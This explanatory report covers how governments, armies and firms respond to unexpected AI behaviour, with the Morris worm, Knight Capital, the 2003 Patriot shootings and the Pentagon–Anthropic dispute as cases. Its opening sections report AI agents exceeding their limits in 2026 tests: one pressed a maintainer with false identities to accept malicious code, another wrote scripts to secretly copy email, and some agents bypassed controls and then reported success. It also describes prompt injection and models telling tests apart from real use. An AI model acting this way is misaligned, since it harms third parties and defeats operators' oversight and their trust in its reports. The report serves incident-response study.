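# How governments, armed forces and companies respond to an unexpected AI system

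## What counts as an unexpected AI system, and who has to respond

An AI system is unexpected when it appears or behaves in a way that a government, army or company had no plan for. Someone then has to notice it, work out what it is, decide what to stop and whom to tell, and usually write a rule for the next time. Institutions did this with simpler automated programs as early as 1988, and did it repeatedly in 2026, when AI agents under test entered the computer systems of real organisations.

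A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question. An AI agent is an AI model with software tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, that let it take actions towards a goal as well as produce text. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers often run evaluations before release and with some safeguards switched off, to see the most the model can do, which makes evaluations riskier than the word suggests.

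### Three kinds of surprise

One kind of surprise is a new model far more capable than officials expected. For example, an exam board might let pupils write their coursework at home because it assumes no software can do it for them, and then a company releases a free program that can. The board's assumption is now false, although nothing has malfunctioned. Even attentive officials can be surprised in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that even developers often cannot predict which new abilities a model will acquire. It also found that testing before release had become less reliable, partly because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

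A control incident is a surprise about an AI agent's behaviour. The term comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards institute, signals-intelligence agency and cyber-defence agency. It covers any event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the limits or oversight set by its operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of an office that allows a purchasing agent to compare offers but not to place an order. If the agent places an order large enough to matter, that is a control incident. (The guidance uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. An executive order requires the phrase in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident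 Response Practices*.) The offending action can also be easy to miss. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, a security firm's technology chief, describes agents that delete data or bypass a control and then sometimes report that the task went fine.

The same guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI disclosed what looks like an example on 18 November 2026. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

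A control incident can be harmless, so harm does not distinguish it from a near miss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 evaluation runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review calls this a near miss, as most people would. It fits the American definition of a control incident better, because the agents acted outside their limits and that definition includes actions that affect no outsider.

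In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Suppose the purchasing agent has copied itself to rented computers in four countries and pays the rent from accounts that the office cannot find. Cancelling its password would no longer stop it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues treated such scenarios as hypothetical and judged that AI systems did not yet have the necessary abilities. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never gain those abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

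Many people use "loss of control" more loosely. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't require the loss to be lasting. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 is broader still, covering any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which would include the unwanted office order. The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the phrase to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by severity and persistence, from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is difficult but possible to contain,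 to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. Stix and colleagues worry that without agreed terms officials will raise false alarms over small events and misread the early signs of large ones.

Keeping the narrow meaning of "loss of control" helps officials know which response is needed, because the remedies have almost nothing in common. Containment means measures that stop a system from reaching or affecting anything outside its intended environment. For a purchasing agent, that might mean cancelling a password. For a true loss of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) says a government might have to shut down data centres, communication networks, factories, robots and electricity supply.

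### Why a control incident is not an ordinary cyberattack

Security staff already have a broad legal definition of an incident. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standards institute's general guide, follows American statute in defining an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security law or policy. The definition does not mention a human attacker, but the profession's habits developed around intruders, and all seven of the guide's examples begin with an attacker.

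An ordinary cyberattack targets a computer system, whereas a control incident starts with an AI system and may have no hostile person behind it. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into a company during a test, causing a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the company. A control incident can also happen without a cyberattack, because an agent may move machinery, send money or write to strangers without breaking into anything.

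The classification depends heavily on whether the agent's actions were "uninstructed". When an outsider hides commands in a web page and an agent reads and obeys them, a trick known as prompt injection, NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The organisation whose systems the agent entered normally cannot know what instructions the agent had received, and a criminal's program and a stray test agent can look identical in its logs.

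Responders who assume they face an intruder may lose time looking for a motive or waiting for a ransom demand. Some of their usual methods also work less well against an AI agent. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 pointed out that an agent connected to many services may keep operating after someone isolates the one machine it was using, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Investigators may not be able to reproduce the event, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. The agent will often give a fluent account of its conduct, but that account can't replace records of what it did.

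### Who can see what

Seven actors recur in these events, and each has a partial view.

The developer trains the model and often runs the agent too. When it does, it can hold the fullest record of the agent's instructions, every command it issued, and the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before acting. It can also pause the agent and others like it. But a developer running many agents may have no reason to look closely at any one agent's record, and staff who do notice something need the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that high-impact steps may need a decision from the leadership.

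Staff at the affected organisation see an unfamiliar login, a changed file or a strange message. They can block accounts, restore data and call the police, but unlike the operator, they cannot stop the agent at its source, and they may not suspect that an agent exists. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the American guidance leaves such organisations dangerously exposed. The guidance advises operators to notify them, but that helps only once the operator knows what its agent has done.

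Outside evaluators, such as UK AISI, test models that they did not build. They have detailed records of their own test runs and can warn the developer, the government and the public, but they cannot withdraw a model that others are using. An incident can also start in their own tests. In the July runs, UK AISI was the operator, and it had left the agents connected to the open internet and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. Because of these conditions, the figure of 10 in 122 does not measure how often ordinary products fail.

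A national cyber agency hears from many victims, so it can spot a pattern that a single victim would miss and warn the others. In the United States, this agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its draft national plan (CISA, 2024) divides the work into four lines of effort: asset response (helping to protect and restore systems), threat response (investigating whoever is responsible), intelligence support, and the affected organisation's own response. Threat response is awkward when the source turns out to be a reputable company's test computers.

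Regulators can demand information or impose penalties within the law, but they mostly see only what it requires companies to report, which leaves considerable gaps. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, observed that the public learned of the 2026 incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. It did not list mandatory reports to regulators among these sources, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

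The armed forces operate automated systems of their own, which they can observe and switch off. They also have technical and intelligence staff whom civilian officials may call on. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a White House task force assigned a senior Department of War official to design the process by which AI companies report incidents to the federal government.

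The head of government comes last, with the widest powers and the least direct information. A president or prime minister can restrict a model, put one agency in charge or call another head of government, but acts on summaries that have passed through several of the offices described above.

### Five stages and three delays

Incident response is the organised work of preparing for, detecting, stopping, recovering from and reporting a harmful event in a computer system. Nelson and colleagues recall that when the previous edition of their guide appeared, in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a team usually finished dealing with one within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

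The American guidance on control incidents has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparing means limiting what an agent can reach, and building and rehearsing a way to halt it. Staff detect incidents by monitoring the agent and the network around it. They also have to protect the monitoring from the agent, which might otherwise alter the evidence.

Staff have to stop the activity and preserve the evidence of it, including the model itself and records of its actions, and these two jobs can conflict. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that, under the guidance, humans should verify the key facts, and any AI model used for cross-checking should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Staff also handle attribution at this stage, which means establishing which system caused the event and whose system it was.

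Recovery means repairing the damage and showing that containment now works before anyone restarts the agent. One test is to replay the original incident against the new controls and see whether they catch it. Reporting means informing the people affected, the government and, where appropriate, the public. It comes last in the list, but National Law Review stresses that it should continue throughout.

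Three delays make it possible to compare responses. The detection delay runs from the first harmful act until anyone discovers it. The attribution delay runs from discovery until the cause is known. The notification delay runs from knowing the cause to telling those affected or the government. In an invented example, an agent breaks into a ferry company's booking system while an AI developer is testing it.

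| Date | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent creates an account in the booking system and copies passenger records | |
| 24 March | A ferry company administrator finds the account | Detection: 21 days |
| 13 April | The developer, checking old test records, recognises the agent's work | Attribution: 20 days |
| 16 April | The developer tells the ferry company | Notification to those affected: 3 days |
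| 22 April | The developer tells the government | Notification to the government: 9 days |

The ferry company learns the cause 44 days after the break-in. Its staff have been changing passwords since 24 March, and perhaps helping the police look for a thief, so the response began 20 days before anyone understood the event. Those measures may have been sensible anyway, but they could not fix the developer's test set-up, which might have sent another agent to another company in the meantime. The developer could honestly claim to have told the victim within three days, and a reader who saw only that figure would think the whole affair had gone quickly.

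Five questions apply to every case, from a self-copying program in 1988 to a frontier model in 2026, because dates alone do not show what people believed at the time. Who noticed? What did they first think it was? What did they stop? Whom did they tell? What rule followed? The answer to the second question often explains the others, because people stop different things and call different offices depending on whether they think they are facing a thief, a software fault or a hostile state. With a newly released model, there may be no harmful act to date the case from, so the useful starting date is the release, or the day the developer first told officials what the model could do.

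## Two programs that outran their operators: the Morris worm and Knight Capital

Both programs followed fixed instructions and were not AI. The Morris worm, which a student released in November 1988, copied itself from computer to computer. The other program bought and sold shares for the broker Knight Capital, and cost it over $460 million in August 2012. This report includes them because official inquiries recorded the human response in unusual detail, and because in both cases people acted before they knew what they were dealing with.

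### The Morris worm

In 1988 the internet was a research network of about 60,000 computers. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer by exploiting flaws in common software and guessing passwords. It damaged no files, but copies piled up on the same machines and slowed them badly. According to the court documents behind eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris had the program check whether a machine already held a copy, but he also had it copy itself anyway one time in seven, and it spread faster than he expected. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, add in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that the check was faulty. They believe people noticed the program only because it overloaded their machines.

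According to Cornell's logs, the worm was released at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. The first reports came about four hours later. Many people who saw the worm misread it. Pascal Chesnais of the MIT Media Lab took it for "a local runaway program". His group killed the strange processes, went out for dinner, and only afterwards realised that the worm was arriving by email. The centre that monitored the military's part of the network noticed nothing unusual because the worm's traffic looked routine.

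The usual estimate that the worm reached 6,000 computers is very weak. Two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own machines had caught the program. Some reporters applied that 10% to the whole internet, and others printed "at least 6,000" without explaining the calculation. The chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% "a pure guess". A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, estimated that at least one computer in 20 was infected, which would mean at least 3,000. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, explains that there was no official count partly because no organisation was responsible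 for making one.

University teams, mainly at Berkeley and MIT, worked out what the program did. Berkeley posted a first repair, for the mail software, at 5:58 on Thursday morning, about 13 hours after the release. MIT finished translating the program back into readable form at about 5 a.m. on Friday, 36 hours after the release, and most sites were clean by that evening. Government staff played a small part, by their own account. The National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency, held a meeting on 8 November, and its *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) record that officials credited an "old boy network" of computer scientists. Eichin and Rochlis also rank the universities first. They were hardly neutral, but they point out that every site that made quick progress had the source code of the software under attack.

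On 9 November a Purdue University researcher offered colleagues a rough machine-generated translation of the program. The Center telephoned one person after another, up to the university's president, until Purdue deleted the file. This showed how little the Center understood, since any site with a copy of the program could easily have produced the same text. The MIT team kept its own, much more readable version private because it feared that a vandal could alter it and release it again.

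### Cutting the connections

Many sites disconnected long before anyone understood the program. Some shut down only their email, while others, such as the Media Lab, left the network altogether. At 11:30 on Thursday morning the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military's unclassified network and the main research network, and it kept them closed for almost a day. The program had entered the first military machine, a computer at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, nearly 12 hours earlier, at 11:45 on Wednesday night.

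Eichin and Rochlis call shutting down email a "serious mistake". The shutdown did not stop the program, which had other ways in, but it blocked messages about how to fix the problem. Chesnais saw this difficulty at the time, and his 3:10 a.m. notice warned users that mail would stay off until someone found a way to kill the program and to tell everyone about it without email.

Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 on Thursday morning with three steps that would block the program, but it was held up at a relay computer that was off the network for most of the crisis. One of the steps closed a flaw in a small utility called finger that nobody fighting the program had yet found. A Berkeley researcher spotted the flaw at about 8 a.m. and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. The MIT team found the flaw at about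 6 p.m., more than 14 hours after Sudduth had described the remedy. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay to Sudduth's warning at about 26 hours, but the time stamps they print add up to about 50, so it reached MIT on Saturday morning, when most sites no longer needed it. Some people would not have trusted an anonymous note from a fake address even if it had arrived promptly.

Complete disconnection is harder to judge. Eichin and Rochlis list it among the measures that worked, because it was simple and kept the program out. But they also argue that sites that disconnected hurt themselves and everyone else, because they could not receive repairs, report what they had found, or pass on mail for the sites that relied on them. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could trade discoveries. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had no specialist in the affected software, received conflicting advice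 and did not get its first repair until Thursday evening. Almost a month later, some sites had reportedly still not reconnected.

Berkeley's first message also suggested a cruder fix, which was to rename the compiler (the tool that turns written code into a running program). Morris's program needed the compiler to install itself, so renaming it blocked the program by every route, including those nobody had discovered. The mail repair alone was less effective. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tried a repair on one machine and reconnected the machine as a test, and the program got back in.

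### A response team without authority

GAO found that no agency was responsible for the internet as a whole. Each site looked after its own computers and each network had its own managers, which had helped the internet grow. In the emergency, this meant that people who detected the worm did not know whom to tell. They had no plan to follow, and users, network managers and software vendors could not agree whose job it was to protect the network.

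Six days after the attack, two officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a team on call around the clock, according to Communications of the ACM. On 14 November a DARPA deputy director ran into the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start the team in Pittsburgh, according to Claims Journal (2015). DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, on 6 December, within five weeks of the attack. CERT had a five-person centre and could call on more than 100 specialists for problems in their fields.

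CERT could recommend measures but had no authority to order them. It filled the most obvious gap by giving people somewhere to report incidents, but it did not settle who was in charge. GAO therefore recommended in June 1989 that the President's science adviser set up an interagency group to make security policy for the whole internet. Current American guidance on AI control incidents builds on this tradition of response teams and voluntary advice.

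### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders after the customer had all the shares.

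In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no colleague checked the work. The signal now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

An internal system began emailing the first warnings to staff at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, before any harm had occurred. Its 97 emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards, although they named the function at fault.

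When trading began, the eighth server sent out orders continuously. Senior staff saw almost immediately that a huge holding was building up in one of the firm's accounts, but they could not tell where the shares were coming from because that account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

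Knight had no procedure for such an event, so its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The fault was that one server lacked the new code. In one attempted repair, staff removed that code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, and customers' orders now triggered it there too. The SEC doesn't record why staff removed the code, but they evidently suspected the most recent change, as most engineers would.

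In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others, many of which it did not own. It ultimately lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

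Since 2011 the SEC had required brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met this requirement, without considering whether the router itself might malfunction. In October 2011 a different Knight system had quoted prices from leftover test data, costing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could fail in a similar way. The SEC (2013) found, among other things, that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first case under the rule.

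### How far the two lessons apply to AI agents

The Morris worm showed that a shutdown can cut off the people who are trying to help. This happened in 1988 because the worm and the people fighting it used the same network, and because nobody, including Morris, could stop it at its source. Each site could only cut its own connection. Most AI agents can be stopped at the source, because an agent usually has to send a request to its model before each step, and the model runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. If they refuse those requests, the agent stops and everyone's email still works. The worm's lesson therefore applies only weakly to an agent under test at a large developer, as long as the developer knows that its own agent is responsible.

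An organisation that a stranger's agent has entered is in a position much closer to that of a university hit by the Morris worm in 1988. It cannot stop the agent at its source, so it may sensibly disconnect from the network, but it may then miss the developer's message explaining what happened. To keep disconnected sites informed, the 1988 post-mortem meeting recommended a bank of telephone lines with recorded announcements, separate from the network. An equivalent would be cheap today, although many telephone calls now also travel over the internet.

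Responders may now be using an AI model to search records or check a repair, a dependence that did not exist in 1988. If the developer suspends the model for everyone to stop one agent, responders lose that tool. In a true loss of control, the lesson of 1988 would also apply in full, because the shutdowns that Gruetzemacher considers include the communication networks that any response would depend on.

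Knight's lesson, that acting on a wrong diagnosis can add harm, carries over more directly. A mistaken repair to a running system did the damage at Knight. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause, just as renaming the compiler worked in 1988. An operator whose agent misbehaves could easily repeat Knight's error by restoring an earlier version of the model when the fault lies in the agent's permissions, which the earlier version would inherit. It is safer to halt the agent first and then look for the cause.

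Halting has drawbacks. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions after the orders stopped, and stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave the database unusable. But the argument for halting before diagnosing the fault is probably stronger for AI agents than it was for Knight, because the diagnosis is harder. Knight's fault would have recurred every time the same kind of order reached the same server, and the MIT team could read Morris's instructions line by line. An AI agent's behaviour is harder to reproduce, and its model contains no such list of instructions. Morris's program disguised itself and erased its traces, but only with tricks he had written in advance. An AI agent can try something new when its first attempt fails, so its operator also has to check that the halt has worked.

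## Armed forces: the Patriot shootings of 2003 and the rules for switching systems off

Knight Capital could have disconnected its router and lost little more than a morning's business, but an air-defence crew can't always switch off a faulty system before looking for the cause, because a real missile may get through. The US Army faced this problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen.

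A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of its crews after the shootings. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary aircraft, where mistakes are more likely, and when the Army introduced it in 1984 it told crews not to use automatic mode. Practice changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each interception by hand.

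### The Tornado

A Patriot missile destroyed the first aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado, as it returned to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

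The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

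The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because programmers had based it on missiles from around the world. The Tornado's descent happened to fit it. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them little about false alarms.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence either. It attributed the mistake to the aircraft's failed equipment, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. According to Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation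 missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor told crews about it.

### The order that fired a missile

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Commanders now wanted a chance to check targets before any launch. Hawley writes that they tried to get it by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, in which they could not fire. If the computer reported an incoming missile, no launcher would fire until somebody returned it to "ready", and a commander could use the pause to check whether the missile was real.

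On 2 April radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare and expected to decide later whether to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode with a target in the computer, so the first available launcher fired at once. As the Patriot missile approached the place where its target should have been, it switched to its own seeker, which picked up a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The missile killed the pilot, who was the third airman to die in the Patriot shootings.

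The new orders had put the human decision at the wrong step. The tactical director understood "ready" as an order to prepare, but with automatic mode on, it caused the system to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In that account, operators at two batteries and a command centre each mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, each site's report made the others more confident, and the command centre deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command said that nobody deserved discipline, but Hawley recalls an Army board recommending a reprimand for the tactical director. Both could be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation.

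Hawley's explanation of the mechanism is probably closer to the truth. Central Command's summary did not explain how trained operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, and Ding also describes false "ghost tracks", which arose when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft. If the radars were interfering with one another, agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence that the missile was real. But Hawley wrote 14 years later, and he had a stake in the explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode before the shootings.

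After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence.

| Period | What had to happen before a launch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Tornado shooting | Under the self-defence rules, a crew could fire at what the system classified as an anti-radiation missile | The crew had about a minute and little outside information |
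| Between the shootings | Somebody had to return a launcher from standby to ready | In automatic mode, that order could itself cause a launch |
| After the F/A-18 shooting | The Air Force had to authorise each shot | Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this |

The last rule almost amounted to switching Patriot off. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule caused no harm in 2003. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

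Commanders changed the launch procedure within eleven days of the first shooting, but the public waited almost 14 months for the findings on the Tornado and 20 months for Central Command's summary on the F/A-18.

### Crews who supervised what they did not understand

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's automated missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain successes and one probable.

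But Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With some 60 batteries operating, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a death. The board also found that the main IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control.

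Hawley doubts that more control helps unless crews understand what they are controlling. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 1991 the Army relied more on automation while cutting crews' training and experience, and Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. He had warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

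Ding puts more of the blame on the way the Army bought the software. Soldiers tried it only near the end of development, when it was too late or too expensive to change the basic design. He thinks even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule it. The Tornado case partly supports him. Better training might have persuaded the crew to wait, but waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real.

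Sometimes the manufacturer's staff understood the system better than its users did. In a press account in the AI Incident Database, a witness remembers officers in a command post staring at their screens when a technical representative from Raytheon, Patriot's maker, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule for such systems is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves every shot.

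Several of the requirements are relevant to the 2003 shootings. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and test it again after any changes. They must also provide training and written procedures. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

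Patriot crews could already leave automatic mode and even abort a missile in flight, so an off switch alone would not have saved the F/A-18. The tactical director also needed to know, at that moment, that automatic mode was on. The requirement to display a system's status may therefore matter as much as the ability to deactivate it.

The rule has weaknesses. More than four years after the directive was first issued, Hawley reported that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script. He also recalled that nobody had clearly defined an older requirement for "positive human control", and that officials considered it met if somebody was sitting at the console. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" could be read just as loosely. The directive also exempts some supervised defensive weapons, probably including Patriot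 in many of its uses, from the special review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need.

It does not apply to cyber tools, so it would not cover a military AI agent that broke into the wrong network, as companies' agents did in the summer of 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Raytheon developed Patriot's software under Army contracts, to the Army's requirements. Anthropic itself chose the restrictions that came with its AI model, Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to the Romanian daily Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

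The two sides then disagreed about the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described broader restrictions in a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, making Claude useless to many of the department's suppliers.

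Each side has a reasonable argument. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work in the middle of an operation, and elected governments do not normally let a supplier choose which lawful operations its product may support. But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, so a promise to stay within the law and department policy would have given Anthropic little lasting assurance about autonomous weapons. A contract term would have bound the department even if its policy changed.

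After talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* (2026). The determination rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

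In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Under the two rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk.

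The final rulings diverged in the same way. In August, Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority needed only to find Hegseth's judgment reasonable. The majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had told the Pentagon a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority held that the law behind this designation, unlike the law in the San Francisco case, did not require bad intent, but the dissenting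 judge thought it did.

Another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), is critical of the ruling. The firm points out that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and warns that the government could treat almost any supplier as a risk if the ability to influence a product is enough. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards. The military also reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which complicates the government's case, although the court regarded the continued work as limited.

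In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar decisions before. Michael said the same day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk.

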